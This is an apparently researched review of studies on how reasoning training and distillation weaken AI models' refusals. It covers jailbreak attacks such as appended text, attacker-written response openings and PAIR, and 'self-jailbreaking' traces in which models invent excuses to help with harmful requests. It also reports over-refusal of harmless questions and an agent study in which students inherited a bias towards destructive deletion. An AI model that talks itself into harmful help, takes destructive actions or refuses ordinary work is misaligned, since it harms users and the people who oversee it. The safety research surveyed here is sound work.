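The comparison is still useful to someone choosing a model. A company that replaces a 14B Qwen chat model with DeepSeek's 14B student to get better mathematics should expect far fewer refusals. But the comparison doesn't show that distilling the same traces into the chat model would have had the same result. The 70B student is the closest thing to a test of that, and it kept more of its refusals on several benchmarks.

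Li and colleagues compared some of the Qwen students with their pretrained bases. Under the attack that adds text to the request, the 32B student was harder to break than its base, while the 7B and 14B students showed no real improvement. Comparisons with pretrained bases are rough, but these don't suggest that distillation made the models much less safe, and it may have made the 32B model slightly safer. The general examples in DeepSeek's data could have taught some refusals, or the reasoning itself could have helped.

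A seventh student in the same study is a clearer exception. DeepSeek distilled it from an updated R1 into the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and released it in May 2025. Li and colleagues compared it with the released Qwen3-8B, which was trained as a chat model and refuses many harmful requests. They used 9,236 SORRY-Bench prompts, including the reworded versions, and ran both models with thinking on.

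| Attack added to the prompts | Part judged | Qwen3-8B | R1 student |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Text at the end of the request | Answer | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Text at the end of the request | Trace or answer | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| Opening words of the response written by the attacker | Answer | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Opening words of the response written by the attacker | Trace or answer | 36.5% | 37.3% |

The student resisted the first attack better in both its traces and its answers. It resisted the second less well in its answers, although the combined rate hardly changed. This is hard to call a gain or a loss overall. The R1 paper lists starting models only for the six January students, so it doesn't establish that released Qwen3-8B is the right comparison for this student.

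Li and colleagues nevertheless write that the distilled models consistently underperform their base models. This is partly because their ranking uses only the most successful attack on each dataset, so a distilled model that improves against a weak attack but gets slightly worse against a strong one counts as less safe.

### Distillation compared with other ways of adding reasoning

Kini and colleagues also ask whether the way a model learns to reason matters. They sort ten reasoning models into three groups: three that learned by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, three in a reinforcement learning group, and the four DeepSeek students. The refusal test that produced the fall from 80% to 20% covers only the students, so they can't tell from it which route preserves refusals best. They do compare all three groups on other behaviour, including toxic language, stereotyping, moral judgment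 and the protection of private information.

| Measure | Chat models | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped responses, general jailbreak | 1.8% | 6.9% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| Harmless moral questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

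Lower is better in every row. The distilled students were close to the chat models on toxicity and noticeably worse on stereotyping, and they refused a third of the harmless moral questions. They did better than the chat models on privacy. Each privacy prompt contained personal details such as email addresses, a few examples of declining to reveal them, and a request for one of the details. The chat models revealed the information 22.4% of the time, the distilled students 5.1%, and the supervised group 82.7%.

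A student can answer more harmful requests than a chat model and still refuse far more harmless moral questions, which doesn't fit the idea that distillation removes good behaviour across the board. The supervised group is an extreme case. It refused 73.6% of ordinary news questions from 2023 and answered almost none correctly. Kini and colleagues describe this as a degenerate habit of refusing by default, and it looks more like the result of a damaged model than a cautious one.

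The audit's summary chart makes the overall decline look more uniform than it is. It shows reasoning models doing worse on all six dimensions, but no single group of models got worse by the amounts shown on all six. The refusal figure comes from the distilled group, the stereotyping figure from the reinforcement learning group, and the toxicity, moral judgment and privacy figures from the supervised group.

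The groups also overlap. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces is distillation whenever another model wrote the traces. The reinforcement learning group includes Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models that Alibaba made by distillation, and DeepScaleR-1.5B, whose developers applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's smallest distilled model. Because each group has only three or four models, and some were trained with more than one method, the table is better evidence about these particular models than about the three methods.

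Kini and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from drift, with a reasoning model behaving worse the more its responses differ from those of the chat model. They measured drift with the KL divergence on models of about 1.5 billion parameters. The supervised model drifted furthest on every set of prompts and its group has some of the worst results, which supports the idea. The other two groups fit it less well. On the toxicity prompts with neutral instructions, the distilled model's divergence was 357 and the reinforcement learning model's was 346, yet average toxicity rose by under 3 points in the distilled group and by almost 14 in the reinforcement learning group. The direction of drift seems to matter more here than the amount. The distilled model's divergence also includes any difference between its mathematical starting model and the chat model before distillation.

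### Whether distillation itself is to blame

In the Huawei ranking, the DeepSeek students are among the three weakest of 13 model families, along with ByteDance's Seed-OSS and version 0.3 of Mistral's 7B chat model. The three safest individual models are gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. All three are reasoning models and the Mistral model isn't, so learning to reason can't by itself explain the students' low ranking. Size doesn't explain it either, since Li and colleagues found no general relation between size and safety, and in most families the larger models were somewhat easier to attack. They interpret the differences between families as a sign of how much each developer invested in safety.

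Alibaba's models suggest that distillation doesn't by itself make a model less safe. Alibaba made Qwen3-8B by distilling larger Qwen3 models, whereas Qwen3-32B went through the full four-stage training. With thinking on and no attack added to the SORRY-Bench prompts, Li and colleagues report unsafe rates of 15.6% for the distilled 8B model and 21.9% for the 32B model. The two models also differ in size, so this doesn't prove that distillation is harmless.

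The most likely difference is what the two companies distilled. Alibaba wanted its small models to copy the general behaviour of finished assistants, with and without reasoning, and its second step trained each student on responses that the student had generated. DeepSeek wanted to show that small models could learn to reason, and it said that it had left out reinforcement learning and that others could add it. Its students trained on text that was about 94% reasoning by token count. This training gives a student little opportunity to learn refusals or to reinforce any it already had.

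A direct test would distil the same traces into a pretrained base and its chat version, then evaluate the two original models and their two distilled students with the same prompts and judge. That would show how much safety the chat model lost and whether the base gained any. The R1 students can't replace this experiment because the only one that started from a chat model is also the largest, and DeepSeek made no matching student from Llama's 70B pretrained base.

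## Why harmless reasoning data weakens refusals

Training a chat model on mathematics, science or code can make it comply with harmful requests, even though nothing in the training data is harmful. Researchers call this reasoning-induced misalignment. In one case, training on 1,000 worked science problems and puzzles raised the attack success rate against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from below 5% to about 80%. The resulting model could still identify the requests as harmful. Experiments have begun to distinguish between several competing explanations for why it complies anyway.

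### Models that talk themselves into helping

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, without adding any jailbreak. GPT-5 scored each final answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as unsafe. The attack success rate was between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models and below 5% for the non-reasoning comparison models. The nine included models trained by supervised fine-tuning, by reinforcement learning and by both.

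Three of the nine are not clean before-and-after comparisons because the models descend from pretrained bases. These models are DeepSeek's 7B Qwen and 8B Llama students and an Nvidia model built on DeepSeek's 1.5B student.

The s1.1 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) are better evidence because their developers started from Qwen2.5 chat models that did refuse. The 7B version reached 80.2%, so its retained fraction is at most about 0.2.

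The reasoning traces suggest how this happens. When asked for a way to steal card details from a shop's customers, s1.1-7B wrote that this was a serious crime, but then that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Nothing in the request implied this, but the model went on to help. In other traces, models assumed that the question was hypothetical or for a story, imagined a good outcome, or speculated that the law might be different where the user lived. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies the kind of excuse a user would normally write to get around a refusal. They found none of the common self-jailbreaking phrases, such as "maybe the user", in s1.1's training data, so the model didn't copy its excuses from that data.

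In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace also described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models directly whether each StrongREJECT prompt was safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" for 95% to 99% of the prompts. This is limited evidence on its own, because all the prompts were harmful and a model that labeled everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

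Self-jailbreaking also accompanies only some of the unsafe answers. Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of them followed a trace with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. GPT-5, which labelled the traces, found 93% of the self-jailbreaking traces in a sample of 250 that Yong and Bach labelled by hand, so missed cases can't account for most of the other unsafe answers. The length of the traces may matter more. Yong and Bach fixed it at 500 tokens for the safety tests but allowed 8,000 for the mathematics and science tests. With longer traces, a model might have produced an excuse more often, or might have reconsidered and refused.

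The share also depends on the definition. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a set that includes disguised harmful requests. It counted every unsafe answer in which the model had first recognised the risk, a broader category than answers in which the model made up an innocent reason for the request. These made up nearly 80% of the unsafe cases analysed, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. In more than half of these cases, the model decided that adding a warning was enough and then answered.

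### What changes inside a 7B model

Yong and Bach then looked for the cause in the activations of s1.1-7B. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes for each token, and it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the direction in this space that corresponds to a trait, researchers average the activations when the trait is present and subtract the average when it is absent:

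$$v_\ell = \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{trait present}) - \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{trait absent})$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activation at layer ℓ. Projecting a new activation onto *v*<sub>ℓ</sub> gives a score for how strongly the trait is present.

Yong and Bach built two directions from the original Qwen chat model, using 100 questions from XSTest. For the compliance direction, they compared responses in which the model followed an instruction to refuse with responses in which it followed an instruction to help. For the perceived-harm direction, they compared responses that labelled a question unsafe with responses that labelled it safe. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so a model can move along one without moving much along the other.

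Reasoning training made s1.1-7B more inclined to help, and this first change appeared before the model had written any reasoning. At the last token of a harmful prompt, the original Qwen model had a very negative compliance score, while s1.1-7B's was much higher. The gap opened in the later layers.

The second change happened during the trace. In 102 cases that Yong and Bach had labelled by hand, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. To check whether the sentence itself caused this, they paused the model there, kept everything before it the same, and had the model write replacements until GPT-5 judged one not to be self-jailbreaking. The replacements changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harm by 0.1, both within the margin of error around zero.

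This is good evidence that excuses change the model's internal state. But the test measured activations, not final answers, so it doesn't show how many unsafe answers would have become refusals without the excuse. An excuse also doesn't always lead to an unsafe answer. After Yong and Bach retrained the model with 50 safety examples added, about 37% of its safe responses still included an attempt at self-jailbreaking.

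A steering test came closer to the final answer. Just after a self-jailbreaking sentence, Yong and Bach began adding a multiple of the perceived-harm direction to the activations at every layer:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

Without steering, about 90% of the answers scored 3 out of 5, meaning they gave an accurate outline with some specific details. Refusals became more common as the steering strength α rose from 0.1 to 0.35. Pushing the model away from compliance also produced more refusals. Perceived harm therefore influences whether the model refuses, though a strong enough push might produce refusals regardless of what had gone wrong in training.

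The perceived-harm scores are more reliable for measuring changes than absolute levels. Before the trace begins, the scores suggest that s1.1-7B represents the harmful prompts as safe if the direction is computed from activations on response tokens, but as clearly unsafe if it is computed from activations on prompt tokens. In the one trace that Yong and Bach examined sentence by sentence, both versions of the score showed a similar drop at the excuses. Nearly all of this internal analysis is of one 7B model trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the same mechanism may not apply to models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning.

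### Four explanations and what they predict

Self-jailbreaking is one of four main explanations for the loss of refusals.

| Explanation | What reasoning training does | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Overwrites the distinction between harmful and harmless requests | The model gets worse at recognising harm |
| Self-jailbreaking | Makes the model more compliant and more likely to find excuses | Unsafe answers mostly follow a trace, and the model still recognises harm |
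| Shared neurons | Changes neurons that both reasoning and refusal depend on | Reasoning data does more damage than similar data without reasoning |
| Drift along a safety direction | Moves activations away from refusal | Blocking that movement preserves refusals, even with the same training data |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, changes in shared neurons or drift along a safety direction could produce the extra compliance that Yong and Bach measured before the reasoning trace began.

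### Testing the forgetting account

Neural networks often lose an old ability when they learn a new task, because the same weights serve both. This is called catastrophic forgetting. As an explanation for weaker refusals, forgetting is more useful in the table's sense, that the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. If it means only that the model refuses less after training, it restates the observation.

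In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. For each original model, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. This is a stricter test than training new probes, because an unchanged probe succeeds only if the information survives in much the same form, not just somewhere in the activations.

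At the last token of the user's request, every fine-tuned version kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation between activations for harmful and harmless requests. That includes a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the last token before the response, the versions that had become at least 10 percentage points more compliant kept a median of 38% of the separation, compared with 87% for the others.

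The models therefore still represented which requests were harmful, but this had less effect on the activations from which they began to answer. The result was less clear for requests from sources not used to train the probes. For those requests, the more compliant versions kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the response. Some of the distinction may have been lost by the end of the request, but much less than just before the response. Cao and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so their results show where the change is but not what causes it.

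Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, did intervene, and their results point the same way. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate of some models from near zero to as much as 85.7%. In the model they examined most closely, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but a stronger compliance signal overtook it. Swapping activations between the original and fine-tuned versions showed that the final layers controlled the switch from refusing to complying. Adding a fixed refusal-style opening halved the attack success rate with no further training, which would be hard to explain if the model no longer recognised harm.

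These two studies rule out forgetting in the strong sense for most of the models they cover. They provide less evidence about reasoning data, because much of the training data was ordinary instructions and answers. Cao and colleagues found that mathematics was among the safer kinds of training data. GSM8K, a set of school word problems with short worked solutions, weakened refusals in only one of the eight models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training on GSM8K and 0.3% afterwards. After training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the random seed.

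*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the opposite result with the same model and dataset, finding that training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K substantially weakened its safety. The outcome must therefore depend on details of the training or the test as well as the subject matter. Cao and colleagues used 1,600 examples per run. They also ran the Qwen3 models with thinking off and limited answers to 128 tokens, so their main experiments couldn't have detected self-jailbreaking in a long trace.

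### Whether reasoning and refusal share neurons

The content of harmless training data seems to affect whether it weakens refusals. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on the math dataset GSM8K and tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. The unsafe rate rose by 5.27 points on average, with changes ranging from almost nothing to 14 points. When they used the same text but replaced the reasoning with a task that only required copying earlier information, the unsafe rate changed by −0.05 points. Exposure to mathematical text was therefore not enough to weaken refusals. However, copying is so easy that it may also have changed the weights less, so the experiment doesn't rule out that any large enough change to the weights would weaken refusals.

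The style of the reasoning mattered more than the presence of mathematics. Yan and colleagues studied three effort-saving habits: accepting a first idea without checking it, relying on familiar shortcuts, and following only part of the instructions. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite long GSM8K traces either to include these habits or to remove them. The table shows the average change in the unsafe rate after training on each version. The second row covers mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

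| Models | Habits removed | Habits included |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four standard models | −2.9 points | +12.9 points |
| Four mixture-of-experts models | +6.4 points | +16.8 points |

Five of the eight models became safer after training on traces without the habits, so long reasoning traces don't have to weaken refusals. But the method isn't a dependable fix, because Mixtral's unsafe rate still rose by 29 points.

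Yan and colleagues propose that the damage occurs because reasoning and refusal depend on some of the same neurons. When they set the activations of the neurons most associated with refusal to zero, the unsafe rate rose by 13.3 points on average, and accuracy on mathematics fell by 18.2 points. Disabling the same number of random neurons lowered the unsafe rate by 2.2 points and accuracy by 7.3 points. These results fit the idea of shared neurons, but they would also occur if the chosen neurons were important for nearly everything the model does. Testing an unrelated ability, such as translation, would help distinguish the two explanations.

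They also devised a measure called reciprocal activation shift, or RAS. It combines how much the chosen neurons' activations shrink on harmful requests, δ<sub>safe</sub>, with how much they grow on mathematics, δ<sub>math</sub>:

$$\mathrm{RAS}=\frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}}+\delta_{\text{math}}}$$

RAS is high only if both changes are large, as they should be if reasoning takes over neurons that refusal depends on. Across checkpoints saved during training, its correlation with the change in the unsafe rate averaged 0.65 over four models. The average correlation was 0.06 for the same measure on random neurons and 0.23 for the KL divergence, another sign that the amount of drift alone poorly predicts the loss of safety. But δ<sub>math</sub> alone averaged 0.54, so including how much the activations shrank on harmful requests helped only a little.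 The correlation for individual models also varied widely, from 0.30 to 0.89.

Yan and colleagues separately examined attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens affect the next one. When Qwen3-4B runs with thinking off, some heads attend strongly to the empty reasoning block, and disabling them weakens the internal refusal signal more than disabling random heads does. The heads kept this attention pattern after reasoning training, even though the model's activations separated refusals from compliance less clearly. Training is therefore unlikely to weaken refusals mainly by damaging these heads.

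### Blocking the drift during training

The most direct test of a cause is to prevent it and see whether the effect disappears. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (August 2026). They trained the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 reasoning examples each, with long traces covering mathematics, code and general problems.

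To find a safety direction, they took 520 harmful requests, paired each with a standard refusal and a compliant reply, and computed the average difference in activations. They then added a penalty to the training loss for moving along that direction:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\big[(h_\ell^{\text{new}}-h_\ell^{\text{old}})\cdot \hat{s}_\ell\big]^2$$

*L*<sub>CE</sub> is the cross-entropy loss on the reasoning examples, *M* is the set of penalized layers, and γ sets the penalty's strength. The term in square brackets is how far training has moved the activation along the safety direction *ŝ*<sub>ℓ</sub>. The penalty doesn't restrict changes in other directions. The table shows the unsafe rate on 300 HEx-PHI requests.

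| | 3B | 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original chat model | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| After reasoning training | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| After reasoning training with the penalty | 10.0% | 11.3% |

Reasoning training roughly doubled the unsafe rate, and the penalty removed the whole increase without any safety examples in the training data. This supports the drift account more strongly than a correlation would. Zhu and colleagues found more evidence against forgetting, since probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones with about 98% accuracy both before and after reasoning training.

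Other results make it less likely that drift along one direction is the whole cause. In the 3B model, penalising seven layers lowered the unsafe rate only to 18.7%, because later layers still drifted. The penalty worked after Zhu and colleagues extended it to 14 layers. In the 7B model, five layers were enough, and extending the penalty to nine raised the unsafe rate from 11.3% to 19.3%. If drift were the only problem, restraining it in more layers shouldn't have made the model less safe. Zhu and colleagues suggest the extra restraint pushed the drift into deeper layers. They also adjusted the 3B layers after seeing that model's HEx-PHI results, so its final figure may make the penalty look somewhat more effective than it is.

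The penalty may also have limited what the models learned. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the 7B model scored 33.3% before training, 35.7% after ordinary reasoning training and 31.3% after training with the penalty. The corresponding scores for the 3B model were 29.7%, 28.6% and 25.9%. Results on competition mathematics were too noisy to show whether the penalty limited learning. Testing a penalty of the same strength along a random direction would show whether the choice of the safety direction matters or whether any restraint on training helps.

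The evidence from individual prompts is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues report a positive correlation (0.48 for the 3B model and 0.28 for the 7B) between movement along the safety direction and the increase in harmfulness. They define positive movement as towards refusal, so the correlation appears to contradict their account, unless they reversed one of the measures.

### How much depends on the trace

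The original Qwen2.5 models never wrote a marked reasoning trace for the harmful requests. After reasoning training, the 3B model wrote one 46% of the time and the 7B model 60% of the time. Nearly all the unsafe answers were in responses with a trace. In both models, about 40% of those responses were unsafe, while the rate for responses without a trace was 1.9% in the 3B model and 4.2% in the 7B. Two-thirds of the unsafe traces mentioned a safety or ethical concern, and more than 90% presented the answer as helping the user.

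This is what the self-jailbreaking account predicts. It doesn't prove that the traces caused the unsafe answers, because the model may have skipped the trace whenever it was already going to refuse.

The penalty affected the two models in different ways:

| | Responses with a trace | Unsafe share of those responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3B, ordinary reasoning training | 46% | 42% |
| 3B, with the penalty | 100% | 10% |
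| 7B, ordinary reasoning training | 60% | 39% |
| 7B, with the penalty | 18% | 42% |

The 3B model reasoned about every harmful request and usually still refused. The 7B model mostly stopped reasoning about harmful requests, and when it did reason, it was no safer than before. The penalty's success on the 7B model is therefore as consistent with self-jailbreaking as with drift, since a model that reasons less often has fewer chances to justify complying.

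The trace may also help explain why some models keep their refusals. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on similar data in two runs, and its unsafe rate fell from 7.0% to 6.3% in one and 4.7% in the other. That model almost never wrote a marked trace after training. Yet s1.1-14B, which also started from the 14B Qwen2.5 chat model, had an attack success rate of at least 60% when Yong and Bach tested it with a 500-token trace. The two studies used different training data, prompts and scoring thresholds, which could also explain the gap. The trace can't be the only factor in other models, because Gemma 3 4B became safer after reasoning training, with its unsafe rate falling from 12.7% to 5.0%, and s1.1-7B was already more inclined to comply before its trace began.

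Researchers could separate drift from self-jailbreaking more clearly by making the penalised 7B model write a trace for every harmful request. If the model still refused, blocking the drift would be enough to protect it. If its unsafe rate rose towards 40%, the penalty had mainly worked by keeping the model from reasoning about those requests.

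## What a student model inherits from its teacher

Training on worked mathematics can weaken a chat model's refusals. Also training the student on its teacher's refusals of harmful requests often helps, but a safe teacher doesn't reliably produce a safe student. In studies from 2026, some students became much safer, some hardly changed, and some became more willing to help with harmful requests than they were before the training.

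### Passing on a safety policy

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried to pass this behaviour from larger models to smaller ones. The seven teachers were open-weight reasoning models, six of which DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The six students were chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

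The R1 students refuse weakly on their own, but the method doesn't depend on those refusals. As in OpenAI's version, the teacher had access to the policy while it wrote the training examples, and a second model, here the classifier Llama Guard 3, filtered out the unsafe ones. The larger teachers wrote fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, so one might expect their students to be safer.

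The table shows attack success rates on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts for five of the students. Each was trained once with DeepSeek's distilled 8B Llama model as the teacher and once with the 70B version.

| Student | Before training | 8B teacher | 70B teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.1% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.7% | 11.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.1% | 26.5% | 18.8% |
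| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.8% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.4% | 9.8% | 19.3% |

The difference between teachers was most striking for Llama-3.2-1B. The 8B teacher made it safer, while the 70B teacher more than doubled its attack success rate. The pattern was the same on StrongREJECT, where the rate was 24.9% before training, 8.9% with the 8B teacher and 45.0% with the 70B one. But the larger teacher did better with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3 1B. Gemma's WildJailbreak rate was 20.3% with the 70B teacher and 41.0% with the 8B one. A further round of reinforcement learning didn't remove these differences. It isn't clear why a given teacher suits one student and not another.

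A small teacher can also greatly reduce the student's ability. Qwen2.5-14B solved 87.1% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems after training on traces from DeepSeek's 32B distilled model, but only 44.2% after training on traces from its 1.5B distilled model. Someone who picks a teacher on safety results alone could end up with a much weaker model.

Most students did get safer on fixed lists of prompts. Pathmanathan and Huang also tried PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the target's replies. Its success rate fell from 68% to 18% against Qwen2.5-7B and from 88% to 68% against Llama-3.2-1B. The main results call for some caution because Llama Guard 3 both selected the training examples and judged the students' answers. The students may have learned to satisfy that classifier in particular, and another judge might find smaller gains.

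### Unsafe answers left over from the starting model

The trained students were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and found many prompts where a student's first answer was unsafe but most of the eight were safe. They suspected that the unsafe answers came from the starting model's behavior, which the new training had only partly replaced.

To test this, they ran each answer through the student as it was before training and as it was afterwards, and compared the two models' activations at the last token:

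$$s(r)=\frac{h_{\text{after}}(r)\cdot h_{\text{before}}(r)}{\lVert h_{\text{after}}(r)\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{before}}(r)\rVert}$$

Here *h* is the activation at a chosen layer, and *s*(*r*) is close to 1 if the old and new models represent answer *r* in nearly the same way. Unsafe answers tended to have higher scores than safe ones. This suggests one could choose among a student's answers without a separate safety classifier by sampling eight and returning the one with the lowest score.

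This ranking, with the score taken at layer 12, cut attack success by an average of 28.2% on DAN (a set of jailbreak prompts), 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT. These are relative cuts, so 28.2% would lower a rate of 20% to about 14%. Choosing the best layer separately for each model and benchmark gave cuts of 42% to 56%, but that requires knowing the test results in advance.

The ranking improved the averages but failed in some cases. For Qwen2.5-7B with the 8B teacher, it raised the WildJailbreak rate from 25.0% to 34.7%. For Llama-3.2-1B with the 70B teacher, it lowered the StrongREJECT rate from 45.0% to 37.3%, still well above the 24.9% before any of this training. The ranking also reduced accuracy, by a relative average of 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

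The explanation is less certain than the practical benefit. Pathmanathan and Huang tried the same ranking on ordinary chat models, using their pretrained bases as the "before" model, and it changed attack success by less than 3%. They conclude that the inconsistency is a by-product of adding reasoning. But the students mainly learned to reason about a policy and refuse, so such answers would naturally lie furthest from the starting model. The score could simply reflect this new style of answer, which wouldn't explain where the unsafe answers come from. If so, the ranking might also favour refusals of harmless requests, and tests of mathematics and general knowledge wouldn't detect that.

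### Refusals copied from o1-mini

A closed model's hidden reasoning can't be copied, so students usually learn from its answers alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with OpenAI's o1-mini in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They gave it about 28,000 unsafe or sensitive prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three chat models on its responses. They then tested the students on 3,150 harmful prompts from a different set, which included languages missing from the training data.

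o1-mini itself gave unsafe responses to 3.1% of the test prompts. The table shows the rate for each student before training, after training on all of o1-mini's responses, and after training on its simple refusals only.

| Student | Before training | All responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

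Gemma's rate rose by 16.6 points. It averaged 19.7% across repeated runs, with little spread, so the rise wasn't due to one unusual run. Qwen3-8B's smaller rise also persisted in repeated runs. Llama's 1.4-point rise was not statistically significant, although the model gave fewer safe responses and more that were irrelevant or incoherent. The main runs trained only a small set of added weights, but updating all of Gemma's weights gave a similar rate of 19.8%.

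The last column of the table points to a likely cause. Another model classified 57.2% of o1-mini's responses as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" responses, which discuss a sensitive subject without giving harmful help, such as a careful account of a controversial historical event. When o1-mini writes a boundary response, it may be judging how much it can safely say. A student trained only on the text gets many examples of engaging with sensitive prompts without the reasoning that kept the teacher's responses safe.

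When Zhang, Liu and colleagues removed the boundary responses, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before training, and Gemma's rise shrank to about 7 points. The comparison covers only harmful prompts and school mathematics, so the students may have been refusing more requests of every kind, and the result doesn't show that simple refusals are better training data overall. All three models lost 4 to 9 points on GSM8K with or without the boundary responses.

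### Safe answers with a risky trace

Training the student on the teacher's reasoning trace as well doesn't solve the problem. For *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Zhang, Loye and colleagues sent DeepSeek-R1 harmful questions combined with known jailbreaks. They ran the trace and answer of each response through a safety filter, then fine-tuned four smaller reasoning models on 1,000 of the responses that passed and 100 answers to harmless questions.

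DeepSeek's 7B Qwen student learned to refuse many more plain harmful requests, with its unsafe rate falling from 60% to 20%. PAIR's success rate against it fell only from 66% to 54%, a difference of six questions out of 50. Qwen3-14B started with much stronger refusals of plain harmful requests, and PAIR's success rate against it barely changed, falling from 92% to 90%.

The researchers read the traces and found five patterns that they blame for the poor results:

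- **Lack of safety awareness:** the trace never recognises that the request is harmful.
- **Strong vacillation:** the model recognises the harm but wavers over whether to help with it.
- **Weak vacillation:** the model rejects the harmful request but wavers over the harmless-looking framing around it, such as an instruction to play a character.
- **Harmful additions:** the trace supplies dangerous details while explaining why the request is dangerous.
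- **Inconsistency:** the trace decides to refuse, but the answer complies.

The filter made most of these patterns rarer, but the share of traces with weak vacillation doubled from 33% to 66%. These traces contain nothing harmful, so the filter doesn't reject them. In an experiment with 250 examples per condition, removing every pattern except weak vacillation didn't lower the attack success rate. Removing weak vacillation too cut the rate from 45% to 21%. Discarding all the affected responses would have left only 6.6% of the data.

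Zhang, Loye and colleagues instead changed the instructions to R1, telling it to refuse harmful requests at once and not to look for other ways to satisfy them. PAIR attacks succeeded an average of 13% of the time against students trained on these responses, compared with 63% for students trained on R1's default responses. Over-refusal rose modestly, with refusals of harmless XSTest prompts increasing from 2.7% to 6.7% for the 7B model and from 2.7% to 10.7% for Qwen3-14B.

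Removing the reasoning trace altogether didn't work as a general fix. Training the 7B student on a stock refusal after an empty trace left the average success rate of attacks on it unchanged at 63.3%. The same data made Qwen3-14B refuse nearly all harmful requests, but its score on a programming test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

Weak vacillation and o1-mini's boundary responses both pass as safe when judged one at a time, but they train the student to engage with prompts it would do better to refuse. The effect of training also depends on how safe the student already was. DeepSeek's 7B student complied with most plain harmful requests before training, so even flawed examples made it safer. Gemma-2-2B complied with only 5% of its test prompts, so it had much more room to become less safe.

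### Unsafe traits in clean data

More worryingly, a student could pick up an unsafe trait from data that doesn't show it, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the original experiments (Cloud et al., 2025), a teacher with a preference, such as for owls, generated sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers picked up the preference, mainly when they shared a base model with the teacher. This is possibly because learning to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and models with similar weights may share behaviour that doesn't appear in the training text.

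In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for the same effect in agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. They fine-tuned a Llama 8B chat model on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response, which gave it a strong bias towards deletion. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers filtered out any plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "purge" or "clean", then trained a copy of the original Llama model on the rest.

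In each of the test's 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the agent could delete something or take a milder step like archiving it. The student's first choice was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

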